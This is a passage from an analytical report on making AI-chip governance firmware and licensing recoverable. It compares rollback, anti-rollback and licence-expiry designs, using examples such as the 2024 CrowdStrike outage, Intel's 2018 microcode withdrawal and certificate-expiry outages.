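The organisations that suffered most in 2024 may still not have the feature switched on. It is on by default in the Home edition, and Microsoft's notes on version 26H1 extend that default to Professional edition computers that no organisation manages. On managed computers, such as those in an airline or a hospital, it stays off until the organisation enables it.

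A second tool, point-in-time restore, returns the whole computer to an earlier state. Campus Technology's *Point-in-Time Restore Now Generally Available for Windows 11* (2026) lists bad updates and driver problems among its uses. The restore points are stored on the computer and include applications, settings and users' files on the system disk, so a restore can also undo recent work. Microsoft's *Point-in-time restore for Windows is generally available* says the feature is off by default on managed devices until version 26H2.

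### The parts of a recoverable chip

A chip maker that plans for bad firmware has several devices to choose from:

- *Rollback* returns a machine to an earlier version of its code or data. For example, someone whose phone app stops working after an update might reinstall the previous version.
- *Anti-rollback* makes the machine refuse versions below a stored minimum. The chip usually keeps this number in *fuses*, tiny links in the silicon that it can burn but never restore, so the minimum can rise but not fall.
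- *Two-copy firmware* keeps two complete versions in separate areas of memory, called slots. If the chip cannot start from one slot, it starts from the other.
- A *protected recovery image* is a minimal program in memory that ordinary updates cannot change. Its job is to install working firmware when everything else has failed.
- An *independent controller* is a separate processor with its own firmware and network connection. It can reinstall the main chip's firmware even when the main chip does not start.

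These parts fit the guidelines that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in May 2018 as Special Publication 800-193 and introduced in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018). OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* explains the three tasks in the guidelines: protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover. In July 2024, Falcon's file checks protected against tampering, and Windows detected the bad memory access and halted, but recovery depended on technicians.

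The guidelines concern attackers who alter firmware. A chip can detect such changes by comparing its firmware with a known good version, but this comparison does not catch a faulty release from the manufacturer, which is the kind of failure CrowdStrike's customers had with Channel File 291. A chip therefore also needs some evidence that its firmware works, such as a successful start.

NIST also assumes an owner who wants the protection. The 2017 draft of its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* suggests that administrators and users consult it when deciding what equipment to buy. NIST's earlier guideline for PC boot firmware recommended anti-rollback protection but did not require it, as Firmware Security's *NIST SP 800-193* explains. Anti-rollback protection would have to be compulsory for governance code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls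 it critical for any scheme in which firmware applies rules that change over time.

### What Nvidia's accelerators already have

Nvidia's data-centre products contain most of these parts. According to the product brief for one version of the H100, quoted in Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024), a separate security device on the board checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU may start and provides anti-rollback protection. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has secure permanent memory for the minimum version number.

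Nvidia also lets operators return to older firmware. A chapter of its firmware guide for DGX B200 servers explains how to force a downgrade by setting a "ForceUpdate" flag, installing the older package and then clearing the flag. The *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, which Nvidia revised in July 2026, still lists the same procedure. The flag probably turns off the server's version check, but a minimum version set in the chip's fuses would still apply.

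Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that H100-generation GPUs running firmware version 1.6.0 in one security mode might "fall off the bus" during start-up, meaning that the server can no longer detect them. It advises customers to use 1.7.0 instead. Customers who use Nvidia's security features with version 1.8.0 or later cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. If 1.8.0 had contained a fault as bad as the one in 1.6.0, they would have had to wait for a newer version.

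Some current Nvidia systems also keep two copies of their firmware, including the GB200, which combines GPUs with Nvidia's own processors. Nvidia's *Background Copy for Targeted Components* gives a command that copies the active version into the backup slot. Afterwards the two slots are identical, which protects against damaged memory, but the previous version is gone. In Nvidia's sample output, the backup slot showed no version for more than seven minutes during the copy.

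An operator therefore needs to know when this copy is made. For H100 servers, Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* tells the operator to confirm that a background copy is complete before restarting to activate new GPU firmware. If that copy already contains the new version, both slots hold it before the GPU has ever run it. A manufacturer of governance code should make the copy only after the new version has run correctly on the chip.

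An independent controller is standard in these servers. Nvidia's *About the nvfwupd Tool* describes a program that can run on another computer and send firmware to the server's management controller, even if the server's operating system is down. According to Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, updating the GPU part of a server takes about 11 minutes, after which the operator has to restart the server. The operator can repair many servers at the same time. The slowest cases still resemble the 2024 outage because, according to Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates*, the operator must cut all power to the server after updating certain components, either by unplugging it or through external equipment.

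Rolling back can also make a GPU's firmware incompatible with its driver. Nvidia's *Version 580.95.05(Linux)/581.42(Windows)* warns that this driver will not start on some H100-generation GPUs with older firmware. An operator who rolled back only the firmware could lose the use of a working chip. The manufacturer should test and publish firmware and driver versions as pairs, including the pairs operators would use in a rollback.

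### Intel's microcode in January 2018

Intel has already had to withdraw a faulty update to *microcode*, the privileged, low-level code in a processor that controls how it carries out some instructions. Intel released the update in January 2018 to protect its processors against Spectre, one of the two flaws that Azure's engineers were then rushing to fix.

On 11 January, Intel acknowledged that some computers were restarting unexpectedly after the update. A few days later it reported similar problems on newer processors but told PC makers to keep distributing the microcode because of the protection it gave, according to OnMSFT. On 22 January it reversed this advice and, as Fortune's *Intel Says the Patch Designed to Fix Flawed Chips Is Faulty* (2018) reports, asked customers, computer makers and cloud providers to stop installing the update. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but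 Intel took 11 days from its first public notice, partly because stopping the update left a known flaw open.

AskWoody's *Intel says STOP installing firmware updates* reproduces Intel's new guidance. Intel had found the cause of the problem on Broadwell and Haswell processors and asked partners to test an early version of corrected microcode for them. It also worked with PC makers to let customers "concerned about system stability" return to the previous microcode. HP withdrew its affected packages and planned to reissue them with the earlier microcode from 25 January.

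Users could return to the old microcode because these processors load it afresh at each start, from either the PC's firmware or the operating system. Restoring the old file and restarting the computer brought back the old behaviour but also removed the protection against Spectre. Peter Weber, who reported the problem to the Linux distribution Arch, wrote in *[intel-ucode] Problems on Haswell, Broadwell and KabyLake* (2018), "We cannot fix that and not providing the updates is also a problem."

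PC makers had to test the corrected version before it reached users, so distributing it took longer than writing it (MCPmag, 2018). Many accelerators likewise reach customers inside other companies' servers, and those companies add their own firmware and tests.

### The owner who prefers the old version

Both recoveries relied on the customer's good faith. A hospital that deleted CrowdStrike's file in 2024 wanted Falcon to work again. In 2018, Intel could offer the old microcode to anyone worried about stability because owners who kept it too long mainly put themselves at risk.

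The owner of a smuggled chip would use the same options to escape the rule. Petrie's paper proposes firmware that stops a chip from running without a valid licence. It notes that an owner could defeat this by installing an older version that the manufacturer signed before licences existed, because that signature is still valid. To prevent this, Petrie proposes anti-rollback protection, in which owners raise the chip's minimum firmware version when they first install the new firmware, and the chip reports the new minimum through remote attestation.

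Petrie also points out that a chip still accepts any signed version above its minimum, even one with a security hole. Suppose a chip's minimum is 5, version 6 has a hole, and version 7 closes the hole and raises the minimum. An owner can install version 6, never install version 7, and exploit the hole indefinitely.

Raising the minimum allowed version prevents rollback to an insecure version, but also to a working one, so the manufacturer has to choose when to raise it.

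### Versions 5, 6 and 7

Suppose that a million accelerators run version 5 of a governance module. Version 5 works reliably, but researchers have found a flaw that lets an operator fake a chip's location. Version 6 fixes that flaw but introduces a fault. After ten days, the module's record of past checks fills the memory reserved for it, and the module stops the chip. Restarting doesn't help, because the record is in permanent memory.

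The manufacturer sends out version 6 using the ring plan for accelerators described earlier. On day 10 the laboratory's chips stop, and the manufacturer halts the rollout. By then 281,800 customer chips have the new version: 10,000 since day 2, 28,800 since day 5 and 243,000 since day 8. The manufacturer needs until day 20 to write and test version 7.

With *free rollback*, operators reinstall version 5 on day 10 or 11, and no customer's chip stops. But they can also reinstall it after version 7 is available, so the hole stays open to any operator who wants to fake his chips' location.

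With a *strict version counter*, each chip raised its minimum to 6 when it installed version 6. No updated chip can go back, and each group stops ten days after its update. The chips then wait for version 7:

10,000 × 8 days + 28,800 × 5 days + 243,000 × 2 days = 710,000 chip-days

This is the same as stopping all million chips for 17 hours. It also assumes that a stopped chip can still install version 7. If it cannot, the loss continues until somebody repairs or replaces the chip.

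With a *delayed minimum*, a chip that installs version 6 still accepts version 5 until it receives a signed message that raises the minimum version. On day 10 every updated chip returns to version 5, so no customer's chip stops. Version 7 starts rolling out through the rings on day 20 and reaches the last chips by day 41. The manufacturer monitors the chips for another 30 days, then sends the message raising the minimum to 7 on day 71.

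| Design | Customers' loss from version 6 | When the hole in version 5 closes |
|---|---|---|
| Free rollback | Almost none | Never, for an operator who wants to use it |
| Strict version counter | 710,000 chip-days | When each chip installs version 6 or 7, by day 41 |
| Delayed minimum | Almost none | Day 71 |

The delayed minimum leaves the hole open for 30 days longer than the strict counter. That is less than 2 per cent of a chip's five-year working life, and attestation would show which chips had gone back to version 5. The delayed minimum therefore seems the better choice for most updates. If evaders were already using a hole to switch off the whole module, the manufacturer might accept the strict counter's risk, though it should still send the update through shortened rings.

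None of the three designs fixes the vulnerability on a chip whose owner refuses both version 7 and the message, unless licences also require a minimum version.

A manufacturer with a strict counter can also take the code of version 5, number it 7 and sign it again. The chips would accept it because the number is higher, and they would return to the old behaviour. If the manufacturer did this within two days, no customer's chip would stop. However, the hole would be open again until version 8, and the method works only if the chips can still install an update. With two-copy firmware and a delayed minimum, the old version is already on the chip, which helps if the chip cannot start or the site has no outside connection.

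If a regulator publishes faulty policy data, such as an incorrect list of permitted operators, the natural fix is to reissue the previous version under a new, higher number. Chips should refuse a list with a lower number than the one they hold, since an old list might still include an operator whom the regulator has since removed.

A single minimum version also cannot ban version 6 while permitting version 5. This matters if the fault in version 6 makes the module too lenient, for example by approving every location, because evaders would then want to keep it. The manufacturer needs a separate list of withdrawn versions, which the chips check in addition to the minimum.

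### Keeping the way back narrow

An operator can use automatic recovery to escape a rule. Suppose a chip with two copies of its code returns to the older one after three failed starts. An operator could cause those failures by cutting the power at the right moment three times, which would return the chip to version 5 and its security hole. The chip cannot distinguish these failures from genuine crashes. A delayed minimum version limits the damage, because after day 71 the chip will not run version 5, whatever caused the failures.

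Restoring an earlier state of the whole chip would be worse. Windows' point-in-time restore brings back settings and files along with the system. If a chip restored its memory in the same way, it would lose its record of any licences used since that earlier state, and the owner could use them again. Petrie notes that signing the record would not prevent this, because the older record also has a valid signature. The chip should therefore return to older code but keep its counters and its record of used licences. The manufacturer must also test that the older code can read records that the newer code wrote.

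Raising the minimum needs similar care, because nobody can reverse it. In a safe procedure, the chip would:

1. check that the message carries the manufacturer's signature;
2. refuse if the new minimum is higher than the version now running;
3. copy the running version into the second slot and check the copy;
4. burn the fuse.

Step 2 protects against a clerical error. If somebody typed 70 instead of 7, a chip without this check would reject all existing firmware at its next start. Step 3 has to come before step 4. Otherwise, the second slot would still hold version 5 when the chip began to reject that version, and the chip could not start if the first slot then failed.

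Nvidia's chips for cars already treat burning the fuse as a separate task. According to Nvidia, their start-up code checks the voltage and temperature, and if conditions are unsuitable, it continues without burning the fuse and tries again at the next start. But the customer must first opt in, and only software enforces that check. An owner who wanted to keep the old firmware would not opt in, so governance code could not leave this choice to the customer.

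A chip also has a limited number of fuses. Petrie guesses that it might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If raising the minimum version burns one fuse and a chip has 60 unused, a manufacturer that raises it with every monthly release will run out in five years. Raising it only for releases that fix a serious vulnerability, perhaps twice a year, would make the fuses last 30 years.

The manufacturer could allow temporary exceptions without lowering the minimum. Petrie's example licence permits one chip to run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which is about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A rollback permission could similarly let one named chip run version 5 for that many cycles, and the chip would record that it had used the permission. An operator with a genuine emergency could keep working for a week, and a copy of the permission would not work on other chips.

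### Repairs that the operator can deliver but not alter

Technicians in the 2024 outage repaired machines by deleting a file, so they needed permission to modify the machines. Firmware can instead be repaired with a signed package. The operator delivers the package to the chip, which checks the signature and version number before installing it. A dishonest operator can withhold the package but cannot get an altered one installed.

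The operator owns the independent management controller, and Nvidia's update program logs in to it with the operator's own user name and password, so a regulator could not rely on it to enforce a rule. The controller can still deliver a repair to a chip that does not start. Similarly, if Nvidia's BlueField network processor cannot start from its own storage, the operator can send it a valid image over USB or PCIe. Nvidia requires that nobody be able to interrupt or bypass the signature check in this configuration.

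The recovery image on a governed accelerator should only be able to receive a package, check it, install it and report its own version. If it could also run AI workloads, an operator would have a reason to damage the main firmware deliberately and use the recovery image instead. If it cannot, damaging the firmware only leaves the operator with an idle chip. The drawback is that an honest operator's chip in recovery is also idle until the package arrives.

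The recovery image needs its own protection from bad updates. The manufacturer must be able to change it, or a hole in its signature check will last as long as the chip. But if every release changes it, one faulty release can destroy both the main firmware and the means of repair. The image is small enough to test thoroughly, so the manufacturer should rarely need to change it. When a change is needed, the manufacturer could wait until the chip has run normally for some weeks and then update the image alone.

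Some designs would remove the technician's access altogether. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a processor that checks how an accelerator is used, inside an enclosure that protects it against tampering. For the strictest uses, the enclosure could permanently disable the accelerator when it detects an attack. The design is meant to cause few false alarms and little loss of reliability, by allowing regular maintenance or tolerating partial failures.

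Neither a rollback nor a later update can restore a permanently disabled chip. In the example above, version 6 stopped chips that version 5 or 7 could revive. But if a faulty update made the tamper alarm too sensitive, it could permanently disable 40,800 accelerators in the first three rollout rings alone. The safest arrangement is to keep the alarm's trigger in code and settings that no remote update can change. The manufacturer would then have to find any mistakes in the trigger before selling the chip, because it could not correct them remotely.

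## What a chip does when a licence or check fails

A false tamper alarm should be rare. Much more often, a chip will fail to complete an ordinary check because a server has crashed or a licence has arrived late. The designer has to choose whether the chip should then *fail open* (keep working) or *fail closed* (stop). Many office buildings have electric door locks that fail open, releasing when the power goes out so that people can escape from a fire. A cash machine that cannot reach the bank fails closed and pays out nothing, because the account might be empty.

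Reporting code can fail open with little harm. If a landmark server gets no answer from a chip one day, the chip keeps computing and the server tries again the next day, leaving a one-day gap in the regulator's records. If the chip still doesn't respond, the regulator can ask the owner for an inventory or send an inspector.

Code that enforces a rule does not have this option. If a chip kept working without a valid licence, a smuggler could escape the rule by disconnecting it. A "stop" message would not help, because the owner could block it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires unless the regulator renews it. The chip must therefore treat a missing renewal as a refusal. It cannot distinguish an honest operator whose licence issuer has broken down from a smuggler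 whose licence the regulator has declined to renew.

A chip that enforces limits on its own location has the same problem. Petrie and colleagues describe a chip that goes into a restricted mode unless a trusted landmark server answers it. If that server crashed, every lawful chip that relied on it would go into restricted mode. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips accept answers from several states' landmarks, so that no single state could shut the chips down. This would also protect operators when one state's servers failed.

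### A licence that the chip uses up

Petrie's 2024 paper gives a working design for *offline licensing*. The regulator signs a small file that names one chip and grants it an allowance of clock cycles, enough for about a week in Petrie's example. The chip then follows these steps:

1. At start-up, and whenever its allowance runs out, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, the name of the chip, the size of the allowance and the licence number, which must be higher than any the chip has used before.
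3. If the licence passes, the chip records the number and adds the allowance to a usage meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

A chip without a valid licence requests one and does not compute. The licence file can reach the chip by any route, so a site with no internet connection can still receive one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that such a site could use a data diode, a device that lets data in but not out.

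Several faults, including a power cut, could stop a compliant owner's chip. In the simplest version of the design, the chip loses its unused allowance when the power goes off, so a power cut one day into a week-long licence loses the other six days. Petrie suggests storing several licences on the chip so that it can start the next one at once. However, this also lets an owner hoard licences in case the regulator later refuses to issue more. To prevent this, the regulator could demand attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences.

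A numbering error could do more damage. Suppose the regulator's software issues licence 50,000 to a chip that should have received number 50. The chip accepts it, because 50,000 is higher than 49. A week later it rejects licence 51, because 51 is lower than 50,000. Once its staff understand the problem, the regulator can recover by continuing from 50,001. But if the software issued the highest number that the field can hold, no later licence could pass, and the chip would stay halted until the manufacturer found a way to bypass its own check. The firmware could prevent this by refusing any number more than, say, 100 above the last one it accepted.

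Petrie also proposes fitting several meters and comparing their counts, which would make tampering harder. If the counts disagreed, the chip would discard the rest of its allowance. An honest owner with a faulty meter would then lose one licence after another.

The manufacturer can correct mistakes in these checks with a firmware update, provided that a halted chip can still install one. The number of fuses is a harder limit, because a chip that burned one for each weekly licence would soon run out. Petrie suggests that the chip could instead request permission from the regulator each time it starts, including a random number in the request as in remote attestation. This would need no fuses, but the chip could not start while the regulator's server was down.

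### Thousands of locks on one chip

A lock in firmware gives an attacker with laboratory equipment a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of separate locks, called security blocks, into the silicon of each accelerator. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and performs it only while it has an allowance. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

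Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number, which the chip sends to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance. The key for this check is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it.

An honest owner needs all these blocks to work. Suppose each block wrongly locks once in a million years on average, and one locked block makes the chip useless. A cluster of 20,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each has 200 million blocks, so about 200 would lock every year. That would add only about 7 per cent to the rate of unexpected interruptions that Meta reported for Llama 3. But if each block locked once in 10,000 years, the cluster would lose a chip every 26 minutes.

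A locked block might also spoil results without stopping the chip. Petrie expects the whole computation to be faulty if any part of the chip fails. The operator might look for the error in its own software, so the chip should report every block that locks.

A mistake in the design of the blocks would be worse, because no update can change a circuit. Petrie accepts that flaws could block legitimate use, and replies that chip designers can reduce the risk with the methods they already use for other circuits. This is a fair answer for ordinary errors, but engineers can often write software that avoids a faulty circuit in a finished chip, and a security block is designed to prevent this.

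Petrie recommends several kinds of block on each chip, with different cryptography, so that an attacker who defeats one kind still faces the others. Each extra kind also adds a way for the owner's chip to fail. One variant uses up a one-time memory bit for every licence, so a chip with 2,000 bits that needed a licence every day could accept no more after about five and a half years. If the issuer lost its keys, nobody could license the chips again, so Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places.

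### When the issuer breaks down

The length of a licence largely determines how many lawful owners suffer when the issuer breaks down. Suppose that each licence lasts *L* days, that each chip replaces its licence *R* days before it expires, and that renewal dates are spread evenly over the fleet. Each chip then always has between *R* and *L* days left on its licence, and renews it every *L* − *R* days. Suppose also that chips keep working for a *grace period* of *G* days after their licence expires.

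If the issuer is down for *D* days, a chip that had fewer than D − G days left at the start will have stopped by the end. Since the time left varies evenly between R and L,

share of chips halted = (D − R − G) ÷ (L − R)

A result below 0 means that no chip has stopped, and a result above 1 means that all have.

If licences last 90 days, chips renew them 7 days early, there is no grace period and a breakdown lasts 14 days, the share of chips that stop is 7 ÷ 83, or about 8.4 per cent. That is about 84,000 chips in a fleet of a million. With 7-day licences renewed one day early, the formula gives 13 ÷ 6. This is more than 1, so every chip stops, the last of them a week into the breakdown.

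Longer licences can delay a shutdown. If the regulator decides to shut down a smuggler's chip the day after the chip renews its licence, the chip can keep running for almost L + G days. The table compares five schemes for a fleet of a million chips.

| Scheme (days) | Longest breakdown that halts no chip | Share halted after 14 days | Longest a revoked chip can run | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
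| L = 90, R = 7, G = 0 | 7 days | 8% | 90 days | 12,000 |
| L = 30, R = 7, G = 0 | 7 days | 30% | 30 days | 43,000 |
| L = 7, R = 1, G = 0 | 1 day | 100% | 7 days | 167,000 |
| L = 7, R = 1, G = 14 | 15 days | 0% | 21 days | 167,000 |
| L = 15, R = 14, G = 0 | 14 days | 0% | 15 days | 1,000,000 |

Adding a 14-day grace period to the 7-day licence protects every lawful owner but triples the time a revoked chip can run. A 21-day licence that chips renew 15 days early would give the same results, so a grace period is in effect a longer licence.

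The better way to protect lawful owners is to renew licences often. A revoked chip can keep running for as long as the longest breakdown that lawful chips can run through, plus the interval between renewals. Shortening the interval therefore stops revoked chips sooner without making lawful chips more vulnerable to breakdowns. A 15-day licence renewed daily keeps lawful chips running through a two-week breakdown and stops a revoked chip within 15 days. For a million chips, daily renewal means about 12 renewals a second, which is a light load for a server.

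Security blocks would create far more work for the issuer. Petrie assumes two licences a day for each block. With a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, the issuer would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. A service of that size would be at risk of the kind of overload that slowed Google's recovery in Iowa.

The formula holds only if expiry dates vary. If every licence expires at the end of the quarter, and the issuer is down from before the renewals until that date, the whole fleet stops at once. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a scheme with this weakness. Governments would jointly approve the firmware that contains the rules, and each version would expire after perhaps three months, or one month in the early stages. If the governments could not agree on the next version,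 every device would lock, and the disagreement could last months, whereas a technical breakdown might last hours.

For large training jobs, expiry dates should vary between clusters but not within them. Suppose that the million chips form 50 clusters of 20,000, with 90-day licences renewed 7 days early. If dates vary from chip to chip, then after the first week of a breakdown every cluster loses about 240 chips a day. One halted chip interrupts a synchronised training job, so the jobs on all 50 clusters are interrupted. If the chips in each cluster share a date, about four clusters stop by day 14 and the other 46 lose no chips.

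The issuer also has to restore the spread of expiry dates after a breakdown. With the 90-day scheme, about 169,000 chips would have missed a renewal by day 14 and would request one as soon as the server returned. Their new licences would all start, and so expire, on the same day. With 7-day licences this would happen to the whole fleet, and the next breakdown could stop every chip at once. The issuer can avoid this by varying the length of the first licences it grants after a breakdown.

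A chip that loses power during a breakdown also loses its allowance, however long its licence had left. Under the 2024 design, the chip can restart with a stored licence. Security blocks cannot do this, because each licence must match a random number that the block generates after it starts. For network failures, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, satellite links, and carrying licences to the site on a storage device. Foster's proposal for operating licences leaves all of these choices open.

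### Certificates that expired on schedule

Expiry dates have already stopped large systems whose users had done nothing wrong. At 04:30 on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that managed phones' connections to O2, a British mobile network, and the software failed. A *certificate* is a signed file that authenticates a public key between two dates. O2 had bought the software from Ericsson, a Swedish maker of network equipment. *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the British communications regulator Ofcom, reports that the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, who at times could not use mobile data, make calls or receive messages.

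Other networks with the same software failed too. Tech Monitor (2018) reported failures in an estimated 11 countries, and Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* lists SoftBank in Japan among the affected operators. Ericsson said the fault was in two versions of the software.

O2 did not know that Ericsson had built the certificate into the program. It tested new software before accepting it, but its tests could not reveal this kind of error. O2's incident team began work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours. Ofcom concluded that O2 had met its legal duties, and it now asks network operators how they manage expiry dates.

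A cloud company that buys AI chips could be in O2's position. It would know when its licences expired, but the governance code might contain other certificates, such as those for the connection to the licence server or the attestation service. The manufacturer should list every date in the code and make sure that the licence's expiry date is the only one that can halt the chip.

Five months later, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, let one of its certificates expire. Firefox requires a valid signature on every *add-on*, a small program that a user adds to the browser, for instance to block advertisements. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons relied on a single certificate, which expired just after 01:00 UTC on 4 May 2019. Firefox then stopped loading them.

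The failure spread gradually, because Firefox checked add-ons about every 24 hours, at a different time for each user. Mozilla first sent out a change that stopped the checks, to protect users whose add-ons had not yet been checked. It began distributing a full repair less than nine hours after it learned of the problem, and most users received it 6 to 12 hours later. If Mozilla had not stopped the checks, about 36 per cent of users would have lost their add-ons before the repair was ready, assuming the checks were evenly spread.

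A regulator would hesitate to give chips a similar instruction to skip a licence check, because a smuggler could save a copy and use it indefinitely. The instruction would need its own expiry date and a number that each chip accepts only once.

Much of Mozilla's delay came from its security precautions. It kept its master key offline in a secure location, and an engineer had to drive there to create a new certificate. The first attempts produced the wrong kind of certificate, and each took an hour or two to test. Mozilla had also switched off its signing system to limit the damage, so the engineers had to find another way to sign the fix. An issuer of chip licences would have good reason to keep its master key offline too, and its staff should practise retrieving and using it.

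Mozilla knew that the certificate was about to expire. It had already generated a replacement, but nobody foresaw that the expiry would disable add-ons (Saint-Andre and Miller, *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, 2019). The company had switched off the check for another type of certificate after an earlier incident, which left staff confused about which checks remained (Mozilla, *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result*, 2019). Its test plan never tried Firefox with a future date. A chip manufacturer can run that kind of test by setting the clocks forward on its test chips.

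Frequent licence renewal helps because staff who do it every day will soon notice if the process breaks. A certificate that the issuer replaces once every few years is riskier, because it may expire when nobody who handled the last replacement still works there.

### A replacement that could fail open

In 2026 Microsoft had to replace the 2011 certificates that Windows computers use for Secure Boot, the signature check at start-up, because the first were due to expire in late June. Microsoft had an easier task than Mozilla in one respect, because these computers fail open. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* explains that a computer without the new certificates still starts and works normally but gets no new protection for the start-up process. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate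 Expiration Nears*, it may also miss future updates to the list of software that Secure Boot rejects.

Microsoft replaced the certificates in stages, according to its published log (Microsoft, 2026). It gave companies instructions in November 2025, sent certificates to a first group of "High Confidence" devices with the January update, and added more devices in February and June. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates to more* (2026) reports that a device received the certificates only after it had shown enough signs of successful updates. Microsoft's confidence rating also depended on the device's model and firmware version, so computers of a type that had already updated safely went first.

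The reported problems mainly concern devices that could not take the update. Petri's *Microsoft Refreshes Secure Boot Root of Trust Ahead of 2026 Certificate Expirations* warned that some older or specialised devices might first need new firmware from their manufacturers. SecurityWeek noted that unsupported versions of Windows would get no new certificates unless their owners enrolled in an extended updates programme. Microsoft published a troubleshooting guide in March. On 29 June, around the first expiry date, it published another page for people who were "prevented from updating", so some devices evidently still could not update. The log doesn't record how many.

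A chip maker could copy this staging when it replaces the certificates in governance code, and it could let those certificates fail open. A licence cannot fail open in the same way, because a smuggler would be happy to run a chip that worked normally and only lacked the latest protections.

### Between full speed and a halt

A fixed grace period gives every revoked chip extra time, even when the issuer is working normally. Designers could instead adapt Aarne and Petrie's proposal for firmware, in which a majority of governments could sign an extension for the current version if they cannot agree on a new one. For licences, a backup issuer with its own key could extend all of them by two weeks if the main issuer failed. Revoked chips would then gain time only during a breakdown. Somebody might secretly sign extensions for favoured chips, which Aarne and Petrie would counter by requiring several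 signatures and having chips attest which version they are running.

A chip could also slow down instead of stopping. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe licences whose expiry would either shut the chip down or reduce its capacity. The reduction could be limited to one function, such as memory transfers. They note that Intel already sells licences that unlock particular functions of its chips.

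Suppose an unlicensed chip runs at a tenth of its normal speed. If the licence issuer broke down, a hospital using these chips to analyse scans could still process the most urgent tenth of them. A team training a model would benefit less, because the licensed chips in a synchronised job would have to wait for the slow ones. But the team would keep the work done since the last checkpoint, and could replace the slow chips at a convenient time.

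The smuggler also keeps a tenth of his chips' capacity permanently. Over a five-year working life, that equals six months of full use, about twice what he would get from a 90-day licence before it expired. He could make up for the lower speed by buying more chips. Reduced speed therefore protects honest owners well but works poorly as a penalty, unless the reduction is so severe that honest owners gain little from it either.

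Petrie and colleagues propose limiting what the chip may do, rather than its speed. When its licence or current rules expired, the chip would return to a *baseline ruleset*, a permanent set of minimum permissions. They compare this baseline to a bill of rights because no authority could withdraw it. It might allow any computation on a small cluster, as long as the chips could verify that the cluster had too little external bandwidth to form part of a larger one. It might also allow workloads that the authorities had signed as safe, such as running a given model with its safeguards in place.

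The baseline would greatly reduce the harm if the issuer failed. If 750,000 chips were running approved models at the time, even the 7-day scheme would halt only the other 250,000. Petrie and colleagues suggest that most chips for running finished models might never need a licence, so that only developers would have to apply.

They also identify the main objection, that nobody could reliably fix a bug or loophole in the baseline later. An authority can make owners install other updates by refusing to license chips that lack them, but this threat does not work on an owner who is content with the baseline, because he needs no licence. Petrie and Aarne raise the same objection to a version that slows the chip, since a security hole in the fallback would stay open without the users' cooperation. An evader could reach the flawed code by letting his licence expire.

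The objection is strong for loopholes but weaker for mistakes that harm honest owners, who would be glad to install a correction if the baseline wrongly blocked a permitted workload. The manufacturer should therefore begin with a strict baseline, perhaps one that allows only a cluster of eight chips and a few approved models, and relax the limits as it gains confidence. Aarne and Petrie note that owners will accept such changes voluntarily because each one gives them more options.

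Even a strict baseline carries risks that the manufacturer could not reverse. Petrie and colleagues warn that people may discover a model's full danger only long after its release, when the permission to run it is already permanent. A baseline would also need more complicated code than a licence check. Petrie's 2024 design halts the chip whatever it is computing, whereas the code for a baseline has to identify permitted workloads and measure the cluster around the chip. Both tasks add code that an attacker could search for vulnerabilities.

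Aarne and Petrie consider a baseline very difficult to build into early versions of the technology. They also doubt that major states would accept losing the ability to do frontier AI research indefinitely, as a long period on the baseline would require. The first licensing schemes would therefore probably have no baseline, and a lawful owner whose licence issuer failed could use the chip only until the current licence expired.

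## Who may push an update, and who may delay or refuse it

If chips need a licence to run, the licence issuer can leave owners with as little choice about an update as CrowdStrike's customers had in July 2024.

An update involves four powers. Somebody *writes* it, and somebody *signs* it so that machines accept it as genuine. Somebody may be able to *force* machines to install it, and the owner may be able to *defer* it. When a bank updates its phone app, for example, the bank writes and signs the new version. Customers can defer it by keeping the old version, until the bank forces the update by blocking logins from the old version.

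### The four powers at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike wrote every update it sent out and vouched that it was genuine, but whether customers could delay an update depended on what kind it was. They decided when to install new versions of the sensor. Mount Holyoke College describes a default setting that keeps machines one version behind, so a sensor is usually not much more than 30 days old. The college suggests a slower schedule for machines that have had trouble with new versions. It considers testing the newest version less important when most machines stay one version behind, an arrangement that in effect relies on other customers to do the testing.

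None of these settings applied to rule files. A customer whose sensors were all two versions behind received the July file at the same time as everyone else.

Within weeks of the outage, CrowdStrike gave customers more control over rule files too, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates*. CrowdStrike's documentation page *default_content_update_policy* lists the current choices. For each of four categories of files, a customer can choose early access or general release. A customer who chooses general release can add a delay of up to 72 hours. Customers can also pause the files in every category except "system critical".

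| Power | New sensor versions | Rule files before the outage | Rule files now |
|---|---|---|---|
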